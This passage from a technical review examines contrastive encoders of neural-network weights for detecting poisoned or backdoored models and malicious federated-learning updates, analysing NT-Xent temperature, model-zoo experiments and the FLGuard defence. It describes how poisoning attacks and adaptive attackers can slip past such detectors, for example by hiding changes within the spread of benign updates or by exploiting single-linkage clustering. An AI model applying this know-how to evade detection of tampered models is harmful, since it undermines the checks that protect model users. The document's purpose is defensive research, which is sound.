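where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the nearest negative. This is a triplet loss with a margin of zero. Only the nearest negative matters, and it stops mattering as soon as the positive is closer. Wang and Liu trained an image encoder with this limiting loss and found that it learned nothing useful.

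As $\tau$ grows very large, the loss approaches

$$\log(K+1) - \frac{K}{(K+1)\tau}\, s_0 + \frac{1}{(K+1)\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

and every negative receives the same push, however similar it is to the anchor. This also works badly on images. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a linear classifier on the encoder's output reached 48.1% accuracy with this loss and 75.1% with the ordinary loss at $\tau = 0.3$. When Wang and Liu kept the equal pushes but used only each anchor's 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy recovered to 74.3%. The encoder evidently needs some concentration on similar negatives, whether it comes from $\tau$ or from explicit selection. For unlabelled models, explicit selection has the same drawback as a low temperature, because an anchor's nearest negatives may well be benign.

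Raising the temperature doesn't remove false negative pairs either. In the earlier batch of 8 benign and 2 poisoned models, 14 of a benign anchor's 18 negatives are benign, so even when all negatives are pushed away equally, 78% of the push falls on benign models.

If the encoder can place models anywhere, clustering the benign models does not minimise the unlabelled loss at any temperature either. The even spread, which had a lower loss than a clean separation at $\tau = 0.5$, has the lowest loss at every $\tau$. This is because the similarities among ten unit vectors cannot average less than $-1/9$, and the loss is a convex, increasing function of those similarities when the two views of each model coincide. A higher temperature only narrows the gap in loss between the two arrangements, from 1.33 at $\tau = 0.5$ to 0.09 at $\tau = 5$.

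### Uniformity and tolerance

Most of what researchers know about temperature in practice comes from work on images. According to Wang and Liu, Wang and Isola showed in 2020 that the contrastive loss encourages alignment, where positives lie close together, and uniformity, where the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Liu added a third measure, tolerance, the average similarity between images of the same class. A loss that doesn't use labels pushes such images apart, just as it pushes benign models apart.

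Their results on ImageNet100 show the trade-off:

| $\tau$ | Uniformity | Tolerance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3.92 | 0.09 | 71.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.69 | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 3.32 | 0.43 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 3.08 | 0.46 | 63.6% |

In the second column, higher values mean a more even spread, and in the third, they mean tighter classes. At low temperatures the encoder scatters images that belong together, and at high temperatures it crowds all images into part of the sphere. Across four image datasets, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the same dilemma and proposes a temperature that adapts during training, because no fixed value gives both an even spread and tight classes.

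Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on the datasets with more classes. Between $\tau = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1.0$, accuracy fell by 1.1 and 3.4 percentage points on the two datasets with ten classes, and by 8.1 and 11.5 points on the two with 100. A detector separates only two groups, so it might work at an even higher temperature, but four datasets are weak evidence for that.

Clusters form at high temperatures even though the nearest negatives still receive the largest individual pushes. In *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023) explain this by the larger number of distant negatives. Suppose an anchor has 5 negatives at similarity 0.9 and 500 at 0.1. The 5 near ones receive 97% of the total push at $\tau = 0.1$ but only 2% at $\tau = 1$. At the higher temperature, the encoder therefore lowers the loss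 mainly by separating large groups, which it can do using easy patterns.

By this explanation, a high temperature may make it harder to detect poisoned models from their parameters. In a mixed collection, the distant majority will usually be models with other tasks or other base models, and only a few models will be poisoned. Training at a high temperature may then cluster the models neatly by task but leave each poisoned model among the benign models for its own task.

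The finding that low temperatures scatter similar items may not apply to models. Wang and Liu crop, recolour and flip their images, so two views of one photograph can look quite different. FLGuard adds noise to only about a tenth of an update's entries, so the two views may be much closer to each other than to anything else. For example, a benign anchor from the batch of ten models might have similarity 0.99 to its other view, 0.90 to each of the 14 benign negatives and 0.60 to each of the 4 poisoned ones. The total push on the benign negatives is then 0.17 at $\tau = 0.01$, 8.4 at $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.6 at $\tau = 0.5$. At the lowest temperature, nearly all the push falls on benign models, but it does the least to break up their cluster because the positive's similarity already exceeds theirs by nine times $\tau$. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, would weaken this effect.

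### When poisoned models are rare

Wang and Liu's datasets have classes of similar size, whereas poisoned models are usually a small minority. Kukleva and colleagues studied imbalanced versions of image datasets, in which the largest class has up to 150 times as many images as the smallest. Common classes did better at $\tau = 1.0$ and rare ones at $\tau = 0.1$. Their explanation is that a rare image has few neighbours of its own class, so an encoder that forms large groups tends to put it in the wrong group.

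They then set the temperature by anchor, with 1.0 for the five most common classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for the five rarest. The common classes kept their advantage, and the rare ones did better than at any single temperature. Setting the temperature by anchor requires some knowledge of the classes, so they also tried varying $\tau$ smoothly between 0.1 and 1.0 every 400 epochs. With SimCLR on the imbalanced CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on a few examples per class from 68.3% to 71.9%. In a separate comparison with another contrastive method, even drawing $\tau$ at random between 0.1 and 0.5 gave 70.3%, against 68.9% for a fixed value.

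If poisoned models behave like a rare class, these results favour a low temperature, or one that varies. The analogy is loose because images of a rare class resemble each other, while models poisoned in different ways may not. The schedule also needs long training, but FLGuard retrains its encoders for only 5 epochs at a time, so it would have to vary $\tau$ from batch to batch instead.

A defender with labels could set the temperature by anchor, as Kukleva and colleagues did, but the supervised contrastive loss already changes what $\tau$ does. Differentiating that loss for an anchor with $|P|$ positives gives, for each positive $p$,

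$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_p} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_p - \frac{1}{|P|}\right)$$

where $p_p$ is that positive's share of the denominator. The loss pulls in positives whose share is below average and pushes away those above it. In the batch of ten models with the similarities just given, the 14 benign views are now positives. The loss pulls each of them towards the anchor with strength 6.7 at $\tau = 0.01$, but only 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$. With labels, then, a low temperature can draw a loose benign group together.

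### The temperatures that researchers report

Work on model parameters offers few temperatures to compare. Lee and colleagues set $\tau = 0.01$ in FLGuard without giving a reason. This is a seventh of the 0.07 that Kukleva and colleagues describe as usual in many image methods, and it is below the range that Wang and Liu tested (0.05 to 1.0). Sibai's triplet loss uses a margin instead of a temperature.

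Schürholt and colleagues include a temperature in the loss they use on whole networks, but do not state its value. They also try a version without negatives, in which the temperature only adds a constant to the loss, so it has no effect on training. The follow-up *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues, 2022) lists the batch size, learning rate and other training settings, but not the temperature.

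The omission matters because both papers combine the contrastive loss with a second loss for reconstructing the original parameters, and how much the contrastive loss contributes depends on its temperature as well as its weight. In the follow-up, that weight is only 0.02 to 0.08. Before weighting, the gradient of the contrastive loss can grow as large as $1/\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.05 can strengthen it up to tenfold.

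In the follow-up, the encodings of most pairs of benign digit-recognition networks had cosine similarities between 0.6 and 0.8, and the values near 1.0 came from the same network at different epochs. The loss pushes away a negative at 0.8 about 485 million times as hard as one at 0.6 when $\tau = 0.01$, 7.4 times as hard when $\tau = 0.1$ and 1.5 times as hard when $\tau = 0.5$. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the similarities were measured on the encoder's output and the loss acts on the output of the projection head.

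None of these papers measures detection at several temperatures, so the predicted effects on a detector are untested. Lee and colleagues vary the share of malicious participants and how much the participants' data differ, but not $\tau$, and the two papers on hyper-representations do not test detection. A sweep over $\tau$ would take little time, as training FLGuard's encoders took 22 seconds on a dataset of handwritten characters. It should include both an attack that imitates benign updates and one that stands out from them, since the derivation gives different predictions for the two. It should also include intermediate temperatures, because in the example with noisy copies the push on benign models was far stronger at 0.1 than at either 0.01 or 0.5.

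## Experiments on collections of clean models

Schürholt and colleagues have applied NT-Xent to the weights of whole networks since 2021. They call the resulting encodings hyper-representations and train the encoders on model zoos, which are collections of trained models used as datasets. The networks in these zoos differ in random seed and training settings, and none is poisoned. The experiments therefore test whether a contrastive encoder keeps information about a model's training, which a detector needs, but they do not test detection itself.

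### The zoos and the encoder

| Zoo | Networks | Parameters each | Saved versions of each | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, seeds only | 1,000 | 100 | 75 | Seed |
| Tetris, settings | 2,900 | 100 | 75 | Seed, activation function, initialisation, learning rate |
| MNIST, seeds only | 1,000 | 2,464 | 25 | Seed |
| Four large zoos | About 30,000 per zoo | 4,970 | 9 | Activation function, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate, regularisation, dropout, share of training data |

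The Tetris networks classify tiny pictures of four shapes. The large zoos, which Unterthiner and colleagues built in 2020, cover handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). All these networks are small. The rank-16 adapter described earlier, which covers a single matrix, has 13 times as many parameters as a network from the large zoos.

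Schürholt and colleagues count every saved version of a network as a separate data point but keep all versions of one network in the same split. Otherwise the test set would contain near copies of training examples.

Their encoder is a transformer, which reads a sequence of vectors called tokens. Each neuron's weights form one token, and an extra token gathers information from the rest. They also tried a plain feed-forward network on the flattened weights. It could not reconstruct the weights at all, yet its encodings explained 85.3% of the variation in accuracy on the seeds-only Tetris zoo, compared with 90.2% for the transformer. An encoding can evidently reflect how well a model performs while losing most of the detail in its parameters.

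The experiments create views in the three ways described earlier: reordering neurons, setting a random stretch of the parameters to zero, and adding noise. A Tetris network has five hidden neurons, so they can be ordered in only $5! = 120$ ways. The MNIST networks have about $10^{27}$ orderings, which is too many for the encoder to memorise, so it has to learn the symmetry instead.

### Contrast and reconstruction

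The 2021 experiments compare four losses. The first is NT-Xent alone. The second is a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder to rebuild the original weights from the encoding. The third is a weighted sum of the first two. The fourth combines reconstruction with a contrastive term that pulls positive pairs together without using negatives.

After training, a linear model predicts each property from the encoding. The table gives the percentage of each property's variation that the linear model explains on test networks from the seeds-only Tetris zoo. The F-score measures how well a network recognises one class, and the ranges cover the four classes.

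| Loss | Epoch | Accuracy | F-score by class | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast alone | 96.7 | 90.8 | 67.7 to 85.8 | n/a |
| Reconstruction alone | 88.3 | 68.9 | 33.0 to 58.1 | 96.1 |
| Both | 97.0 | 90.2 | 69.4 to 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Reconstruction and positives only | 94.0 | 69.9 | 32.5 to 58.8 | 95.9 |

The negatives account for most of the improvement. Without them, the result for accuracy falls from 90.2% to 69.9%, about the same as with reconstruction alone. This fits the earlier derivation from the loss, since most negatives differ from the anchor in accuracy. Of these properties, the F-scores are the most relevant to targeted attacks, which may damage a single class, but here they vary only with the seed and the amount of training.

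Shrinking the encoding also hurts results less with the contrastive loss than with reconstruction. When Schürholt and colleagues cut the encoding from 50 numbers to 20, the result for accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with contrast alone and by 8.9 with reconstruction alone. But the advantage over reconstruction may not hold for every collection. On some larger collections, the version without negatives did better than the full combination, and Schürholt and colleagues report only the better of the two for each collection.

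In a 2022 follow-up, Schürholt and colleagues found that networks decoded from the 2021 encodings performed at about the level of random guessing, despite good reconstruction scores. Layers with large, widely spread weights contribute most to squared error, so the decoder had replaced layers of small weights with roughly their average. Dividing each layer's error by the variance of that layer's weights largely solved the problem. A detector that relies on the original reconstruction loss could miss a backdoor for the same reason if the attack changes only a layer of small weights.

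### The effect of each view

Schürholt and colleagues tested the views by measuring how much of the variation in the original weights the decoder recovered, again on the seeds-only Tetris zoo.

| Views used | Reconstruction alone | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 49.2 |
| Noise | 88.8 | 59.4 |
| Zeroed stretches | 89.8 | 67.3 |
| Reordering | 95.5 | 72.9 |
| Reordering and noise | 95.6 | 81.9 |
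| Reordering and zeroed stretches | 96.1 | 84.1 |
| All three | 96.1 | 84.1 |

With both losses, removing reordering from the full set lowers the score from 84.1% to 65.4%. Removing zeroed stretches lowers it by 2.2 points, and removing noise does not lower it. Schürholt and colleagues found noise inconsistent and hard to tune, and left it out of their later experiments.

FLGuard creates its views only with noise, so this result is a reason for caution, but it is not conclusive. The test measures reconstruction rather than the prediction of any property, and it excludes the version trained with contrast alone because that version has no decoder. Reordering also matters less for local updates, which already share an order.

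### More varied zoos

Training epoch is easy to recover when only the seed varies, but in the Tetris zoo with different settings, the variation in epoch explained by the combined loss drops from 97.0% to 16.7%. For accuracy, it drops only from 90.2% to 83.7%. The learning rates in this zoo differ by a factor of up to 100, so two networks at epoch 30 may have reached very different stages of learning. A property can therefore seem easy to detect only because everything else is constant, and this could also happen with poisoning.

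The next table compares hyper-representations on the large MNIST zoo with two simpler inputs to the same kind of linear model: the raw weights, and each layer's mean, variance and quantiles. The first five rows give the percentage of variation explained, and the last three give the percentage of networks classified correctly.

| Property | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Hyper-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
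| Accuracy | 74.7 | 81.5 | 94.9 |
| Epoch | 25.8 | 33.2 | 50.0 |
| Learning rate | 29.3 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| Dropout | 28.5 | 19.2 | 35.8 |
| Share of training data | 3.8 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Activation function | 88.6 | 81.1 | 88.7 |
| Optimiser | 76.7 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Initialisation | 94.6 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

The encoder makes accuracy much easier to predict, but it loses information about the optimiser and the initialisation that a linear model could extract from the weights. It loses the same information on the other three large zoos. If it also loses the trace of an attack, as it does the initialisation, contrastive training would make detection worse. A contrastive detector should therefore have to beat a linear classifier on the same inputs before anyone credits the contrastive loss.

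Raw weights predict the initialisation method well in the large zoos partly because the networks there share a seed. In a separate MNIST zoo with four initialisation methods and a new random seed for each network, raw weights predicted the method with only 38.3% accuracy. Schürholt and colleagues warn that a shared seed can create shortcuts. In a labelled collection, the seed could mislead a detector in the same way as training length.

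### Transfer to other zoos

Schürholt and colleagues also trained the encoder and the linear model on one large zoo and applied both to the other three. The four zoos share an architecture and a range of training settings, so they differ mainly in their images.

One test ranks networks by their generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The ranking is scored with Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. Hyper-representations average 0.43 on the zoo they were trained on and about 0.13 over the 12 transfers to other zoos. Layer statistics average 0.35 and 0.14, so hyper-representations have no overall advantage on new zoos.

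Layer statistics score higher than the encoder for epoch. An encoder trained on the MNIST zoo scores 0.46 on MNIST, 0.33 on SVHN and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, while layer statistics score 0.47, 0.46 and 0.41.

Predictions of accuracy fail more severely. The MNIST encoder explains 89.4% of the variation in accuracy in its own zoo, but −137% on SVHN and −153% on CIFAR-10. A negative value means that the predictions have larger errors than guessing the zoo's average accuracy for every network. On the seeds-only zoos, the predictions for SVHN kept the right order but were biased. A detector's scores could be biased in the same way on a new collection. Its AUROC could stay high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold chosen on the old collection flagged almost every model or almost none.

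### Models with a common ancestor

Public models also differ in the base models they start from. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, group models into trees, each made up of models that descend from one ancestor by fine-tuning. To measure the effect of ancestry, they trained two sets of 500 small image classifiers, with each classifier trained on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50. The classifiers in the first set all started from a single model that had trained for one epoch on other classes, while those in the second set each started from their own random weights.

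A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights which classes the network had learned. It was 84.4% accurate on the first set and 50.2% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. The difference came from one epoch of shared training.

Adding models from other trees lowered accuracy. With 350 training models from one tree, accuracy on that tree was 84.4%. It was 75.2% with 700 models from two trees, 68.6% with 1,050 from three and 72.4% with 1,400 from four. Adding models from the same tree raised accuracy.

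These experiments use no contrastive loss, but such a loss makes mixed collections harder still. Suppose a batch has 32 models, 8 from each of four bases, with two views of each. An encoder that represented only the base could space the four groups evenly, with similarity $-1/3$ between groups. At $\tau = 0.5$ its loss would be $\log(15 + 48e^{-8/3}) = 2.91$, compared with $\log 63 = 4.14$ for an encoder with constant output. The loss would fall substantially without the encoder learning anything about training data or attacks. Drawing each batch from a single base prevents this, as it does for matched pairs.

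Subtracting the base weights only partly solves the problem, because neuron 5 in one base model may have a different function from neuron 5 in another. The same attack can then change different entries of the weight difference.

Defenders can often group models by base model. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face with recorded ancestry and found that 20 model trees covered half of them. But according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), over 60% of models on the site lack information about their heritage. That study also found that the distance between two models' weights correlates with their distance on the tree. Horwitz and colleagues sorted their own models into trees by weight distance without error.

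Their method, ProbeX, trains a separate small encoder for each tree. It multiplies one layer's weight matrix $X$ by learned vectors $u_l$ and adds up the processed results:

$$e = \sum_l M_l\,\text{ReLU}(V^\top X u_l)$$

where $V$ and the matrices $M_l$ are also learned. On 4,000 larger classifiers from four trees, ProbeX told whether a class had been in the training data with an average accuracy of 79.9%. Layer statistics scored between 50.2% and 63.1%. Each class made up only 2% of a model's training data, so a small part of the data can leave a readable trace in the weights. Poisoned examples at a similar rate might leave one too. However, each class appeared in about half of the training models, so the encoder had hundreds of examples of its trace, whereas a new attack offers none.

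ProbeX needs a separate encoder for each new tree. Training one takes less than ten minutes, but a detector would also need poisoned and benign examples from the new base.

### A contrastive encoder on unfamiliar models

Horwitz and colleagues trained an encoder with a contrastive loss on 10,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on 5 to 10 images of one kind of object or animal. Each adapter's positive is the encoded name of its class, and its negatives are the encoded names of other classes. On 30 classes absent from training, the encoder picked the right name 89.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing.

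Without the ReLU in the formula above, accuracy on these new classes was 56.4%. On classes seen in training, the two versions scored 97.3% and 95.3%, so a test on familiar classes would have shown little difference between them. A detector that scores well on familiar attacks could likewise do much worse on new ones.

In the experiment closest to anomaly detection, they treated the adapters for one of the new classes as normal and looked for adapters trained on other classes. They scored each adapter by its average distance to the nearest normal examples. AUROC was 0.70 with one neighbour and 0.79 with all of them, compared with about 0.50 for raw weights. Even the best result ranks about one in five pairs of normal and anomalous adapters in the wrong order. The encodings were therefore mediocre for spotting outliers, although they identified the exact class 91.3% of the time with a single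 neighbour.

### Learning from uncurated public models

In 2024 Schürholt and colleagues introduced SANE, a successor to hyper-representations for larger networks. It cuts the weights into fixed-length tokens and trains on short windows of them. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), Falk, Schürholt and colleagues adapted SANE to 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face. They kept both losses but created views only by zeroing stretches and adding noise. They dropped reordering because, without documentation, they could not tell which reorderings preserved a model's function.

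They mainly tested whether the decoder could generate useful starting weights. After five epochs of further training on ImageNet, generated networks of 25 architectures averaged 60.5% accuracy. Networks trained from scratch averaged 40.4%, and those from an encoder trained on a single zoo averaged 30.7%. Variety helped here, but in the experiment by Horwitz and colleagues, models from other trees did harm. The two tasks are very different, since good starting weights need only general structure, while identifying a model's training data requires detecting small differences between related models. Poison detection is more like the second task.

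SANE also summarises a model by averaging the encodings of all its tokens, which could dilute a local attack. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 12 million parameters, gives roughly 52,000 tokens of 230 weights each. If an attack changed the encodings of only 50 tokens, the average over all tokens would move by about a thousandth of the mean change in those 50.

*WeightCLIP* (2026) builds on SANE and uses information about each model's training dataset to shape the encodings. This could help an encoder keep traces of the data, but a dataset's description would not normally mention the poison.

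### Poisoning as one property among many

The zoos in these studies vary ordinary training choices, as do others described in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), including one of over 1.7 million sparsified networks that differ in settings such as optimiser, dropout and seed. The models of Falk and colleagues are a partial exception, because the study checked only that each model loaded and could be cut into tokens, so some may be poisoned without anyone knowing. Using any of these encoders to detect poisoned models is therefore an extrapolation.

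Extrapolating from clean models to poisoned ones is most plausible for untargeted attacks, because these lower accuracy, which the encoders capture well. However, low accuracy can also have causes other than poisoning. To detect a backdoor, the encoder would have to capture some other trace of the attack.

The loss itself gives little reason to record a rare one. Suppose a property takes value $v$ in a share $q_v$ of the models, and the encoder pushes models with different values so far apart that they no longer count in the denominator. For an anchor with value $v$, only about a share $q_v$ of the negatives still matters, so the loss falls by about $-\log q_v$. On average over a large collection, the reduction is

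$$-\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

which is the entropy of the property. For 75 equally common training epochs it is 4.32. For poisoning it is 0.69 if half the models are poisoned, and only 0.056 if one in a hundred is. An encoder trained without labels on a realistic repository would therefore gain far more from recording almost any ordinary difference in training.

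## Experiments on updates in federated learning

Federated learning suits a contrastive detector better than a public repository does, partly because experimenters often let attackers control a fifth of the participants or more. When one in five participants is an attacker, the entropy of whether a given participant is an attacker is 0.50 nats, about nine times its value when one in a hundred is. FLGuard is the most extensive test of a contrastive detector in this setting.

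### How FLGuard filters a round

Lee and colleagues designed FLGuard to work without clean data and without knowing how many participants are malicious. In each round, the server takes six steps:

1. It shortens every update to 3,072 values in two ways. One version keeps the entries that vary most across participants, and the other keeps a random selection.
2. It scales the values to lie between −1 and 1, keeping their signs.
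3. It passes each version through its own encoder, which outputs another 3,072 values.
4. It reduces each encoder's output to two numbers per update with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the outputs vary most.
5. It splits the updates into two clusters, once for each encoder, and treats the larger cluster as benign.
6. It averages only the updates that both encoders place in the larger cluster.

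Every five rounds, the server retrains both encoders on the updates from the last five rounds and uses them for the next five. It makes each view by adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to about a tenth of an update's entries. A batch of 32 updates gives 64 views, which form 32 positive and 1,984 negative pairs. If 26 of the updates are benign and 6 are poisoned, 1,360 of the negative pairs are false negatives. With $\tau = 0.01$, the loss concentrates on each anchor's closest negatives.

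The encoders are trained only briefly. In the experiments on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, each round has 60 participants, so the encoders learn from 300 updates. Five epochs in batches of 32 amount to about 50 training steps, while a single layer with 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 9.4 million weights.

### Accuracy under attack

Lee and colleagues ran FLGuard on four collections of data. They divided MNIST among the participants once evenly and once unevenly, divided CIFAR-10 evenly, and used FEMNIST, which has 62 classes and comes already split among 3,400 participants with different amounts of data. In the main experiments, 20% of the participants in each round were malicious. The comparison includes six other defences:

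- Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter.
- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie close to their neighbours.
- Bulyan combines the previous two ideas.
- DnC discards the updates that lie furthest out along the main direction of variation.
- SignGuard clusters updates by the signs of their entries.
- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server trains on clean data of its own.

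The next table shows how often the global model was most accurate with FLGuard, by what the attacker controlled and knew.

| Attacker controls | Knows benign updates | Knows the server's defence | FLGuard best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole device | Yes | Yes | 18 of 24 |
| Whole device | No | Yes | 21 of 24 |
| Whole device | Yes | No | 17 of 24 |
| Whole device | No | No | 21 of 28 |
| Training data only | No | No | 5 of 8 |

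The paper gives 21 of 28 as 67%, but it is 75%. The first two rows cover attacks that search for the most harmful update a known defence will accept. FLGuard came first in 39 of these 48 cases, but in about half of those 39 it beat the best rival by less than one percentage point. The tables give one accuracy per case, and chance variation may be larger than one point. On CIFAR-10, for example, trimmed mean reached 75.28% under one attack, while plain averaging reached 73.54% with no attack.

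Against LIE, an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of benign updates, FLGuard was best in only 8 of 16 cases, but it was at most 2.4 points behind the best defense in the other eight. Most of the other defenses also withstood the attack.

FEMNIST provides much stronger evidence. FLGuard reached 84.74% accuracy without an attack and at least 81.5% under every attack. Its average under attack was 83.58%, with a standard deviation of 0.89, whereas SignGuard averaged 62.68%, with a standard deviation of 32.54. Under a Min-Max attack by an attacker who knew neither the benign updates nor the defence, FLGuard reached 82.63%, while DnC fell to 5.25%, FLTrust to 6.17% and SignGuard to 8.13%. Lee and colleagues discuss only these three rivals, but their tables also show 71.05% for trimmed mean and 60.39% for Bulyan.

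They also varied the share of malicious participants on FEMNIST from 0% to 40%. Under the Min-Sum attack, which limits the sum of a malicious update's squared distances to the benign ones instead of its largest distance, only FLGuard stayed close to the accuracy without an attack, while the other defences dropped below 10%. On CIFAR-10, FLGuard's accuracy also stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack as the participants' data became more uneven.

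FLGuard lost the most accuracy to label flipping, one of the simplest attacks. When malicious participants trained on flipped labels, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.73% to 68.06%, while SignGuard kept 71.67%. FLGuard ranked first in five label-flipping tests, but one was a tie and its lead in the others was 0.15 points or less. Label flipping may be harder to detect because participants who train on flipped labels send updates that differ from one another, while in most attacks that edit updates directly, they appear to upload copies of one altered average, which are easy to group. But differences between updates do not defeat FLGuard on their own. It kept 83.79% accuracy on FEMNIST when malicious participants reversed their own updates, which presumably differed from one another but still shared a general direction.

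### Accuracy and detection rates

None of these figures shows how many malicious participants FLGuard caught. Lee and colleagues report no error rates for individual participants, even in the appendix, and a model's final accuracy is a poor substitute for those rates.

Suppose 12 of 60 participants upload $g + \gamma p$, where $g$ is the average benign update and $\gamma p$ is the harmful change. Without a filter, the server's average includes $(12/60)\gamma p = 0.20\gamma p$. If a filter misses 3 of the 12 and keeps every benign update, the average includes $(3/51)\gamma p \approx 0.059\gamma p$. The harmful change in the average is then 71% smaller, so the final accuracy might look almost normal even though the filter missed a quarter of the attackers.

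Wrongly rejecting benign updates can be just as hard to notice. Discarding 24 of the 48 benign updates at random makes the average noisier by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$. If the participants have similar data, accuracy may fall very little, even though 24 honest participants have no influence on the model.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang et al., 2025) measured how often several detectors flag honest participants, but did not test FLGuard. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, FLAME, which clusters updates by cosine similarity, classified 57% of participants correctly and flagged the other 43%, though all were honest. FLDetector, which checks whether a participant's updates are consistent over time, classified 65% correctly, and FLTrust 82%.

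FLAME does much better when judged by accuracy. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 17 defences against 15 attacks, reports that FLAME averaged 74.6% accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-10 when attackers edited their updates directly. With no attack, the average across all the defences was 74.7%. On unevenly divided data, the corresponding figures were 51.7% and 63.0%. The two studies use different networks and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a filter can reject many honest participants without losing much accuracy, at least when their data are similar.

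The error rates should be read with some caution because the columns for false positives and false negatives are probably swapped. Under one attack, Dou and colleagues report that FLAME classified 78% of participants correctly, with a false positive rate of 9% and a false negative rate of 28%. With 30% of participants malicious, those rates would give 85% correct, while exchanging them gives the reported 78%.

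### Two clusters in every round

FLGuard always splits the updates into two clusters, even if every participant is honest. In a round with no attack, it could therefore discard up to half of the benign updates, or more after combining the two encoders' results. Yet its accuracy without an attack was never more than one point below that of plain averaging.

A possible explanation is that FLGuard uses single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. When two clusters remain, the widest gap separates them. If benign updates spread out without any large gap, the smaller cluster may consist of one unusual participant, and the server loses almost nothing by discarding it. On FEMNIST without an attack, FLGuard even did slightly better than plain averaging (84.74% versus 84.11%). Lee and colleagues credit the removal of all malicious participants, but this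 run had none, so chance or the removal of unusual benign updates is a likelier cause.

The same rule can fail when there is an attack. Suppose 12 malicious updates lie close together, at a distance of 3 from the nearest benign update, and one benign update lies at a distance of 4 from everything else. The widest gap then surrounds that one benign update, so the server discards it and keeps the other 59, including all 12 malicious ones. The second encoder may still catch them, because an update must pass both filters. However, using both filters can also reject more benign updates. If each filter wrongly rejected 10% of benign updates and their errors were independent, together they would reject 19%.

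Attackers who send unrelated updates may be a greater threat to this rule than those who coordinate. In the Gaussian attack, each malicious participant sends its own random vector. If the encoders preserve the differences between these vectors, the widest gap will probably separate only one or a few of them and leave the rest in the larger cluster. Lee and colleagues did not test this attack, which was the most damaging of the eight direct edits that Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. It lowered the average accuracy across defences and settings from 71.2% to 50.3%.

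### The benign majority

FLGuard requires a benign majority in each round, which is stricter than requiring one in the whole federation. Lee and colleagues fixed the malicious share per round, so they did not test what happens when that share varies by chance.

Suppose 40% of 3,400 participants are malicious and the server draws 60 at random each round. On average, 24 of the 60 will be malicious, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, so malicious participants will form a majority in about 4% of rounds, or about 60 of the 1,500 rounds in a FEMNIST experiment. In those rounds, if the server separated malicious updates from honest ones perfectly, it would keep only the malicious ones. If 20% of participants were malicious, they would almost never form a majority. An attacker could make malicious majorities more frequent by registering many false participants or by making its participants available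 more often than honest ones.

### What the encoder contributes

FLGuard shortens updates in two ways and also uses a contrastive encoder, PCA, clustering and a vote between two filters. Lee and colleagues do not report a run that clusters the same shortened updates without contrastive training, so their results do not show how much the encoder adds.

PCA alone might do a good deal of the work. Take the earlier Min-Max example, in which the benign updates lie at a distance of $R$ from their average, with 48 benign participants and 12 malicious ones who all upload the same update. As before, $r$ is the length of the harmful change. The variance of the 60 updates along the attack direction is

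$$\frac{12}{60} \cdot \frac{48}{60} \cdot r^2 = 0.16\,r^2$$

and along any other direction it is at most $R^2/60$. The attack therefore becomes the first principal component as soon as $r$ exceeds about $0.32R$. At that length, raw distances would still make the attackers look like the most typical participants, but PCA would place them together at one end of the first axis, without any encoder.

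When participants have very different data, real benign updates may vary mostly along a few directions, which could push the attack out of the first two components. An encoder could help by reducing the differences between benign updates, but training it with a loss that separates individual participants is unlikely to have that effect.

DnC is the closest comparison without contrastive learning. Like FLGuard, it samples entries at random and looks for the main direction of variation, but it failed on FEMNIST under attacks that FLGuard withstood. The encoder could explain the difference, but FLGuard also selects entries by variance, rescales them, clusters in two dimensions and requires two filters to agree. DnC also discards a fixed number of updates, which depends on an estimate of how many participants are malicious.

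Two additional runs would settle most of this: one that applies PCA and clustering directly to the 3,072 scaled values, and one that uses encoders with random, untrained weights. A wide random layer roughly preserves the relative distances between its inputs, so an untrained encoder might perform almost as well as one trained for 50 steps.

### Attackers who know the encoder

Lee and colleagues also tested FLGuard against an attacker who obtains both encoders each time the server retrains them. The attacker takes a fixed harmful direction, opposite in sign to the average update, and searches for the largest $\gamma$ for which FLGuard still classifies the update as benign.

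| Data | No attack | Attacker also knows benign updates | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 97.24% | 96.85% | 97.06% |
| CIFAR-10, even | 72.73% | 72.02% | 72.36% |
| MNIST, uneven | 96.79% | 96.06% | 96.71% |
| FEMNIST | 84.74% | 81.86% | 83.44% |

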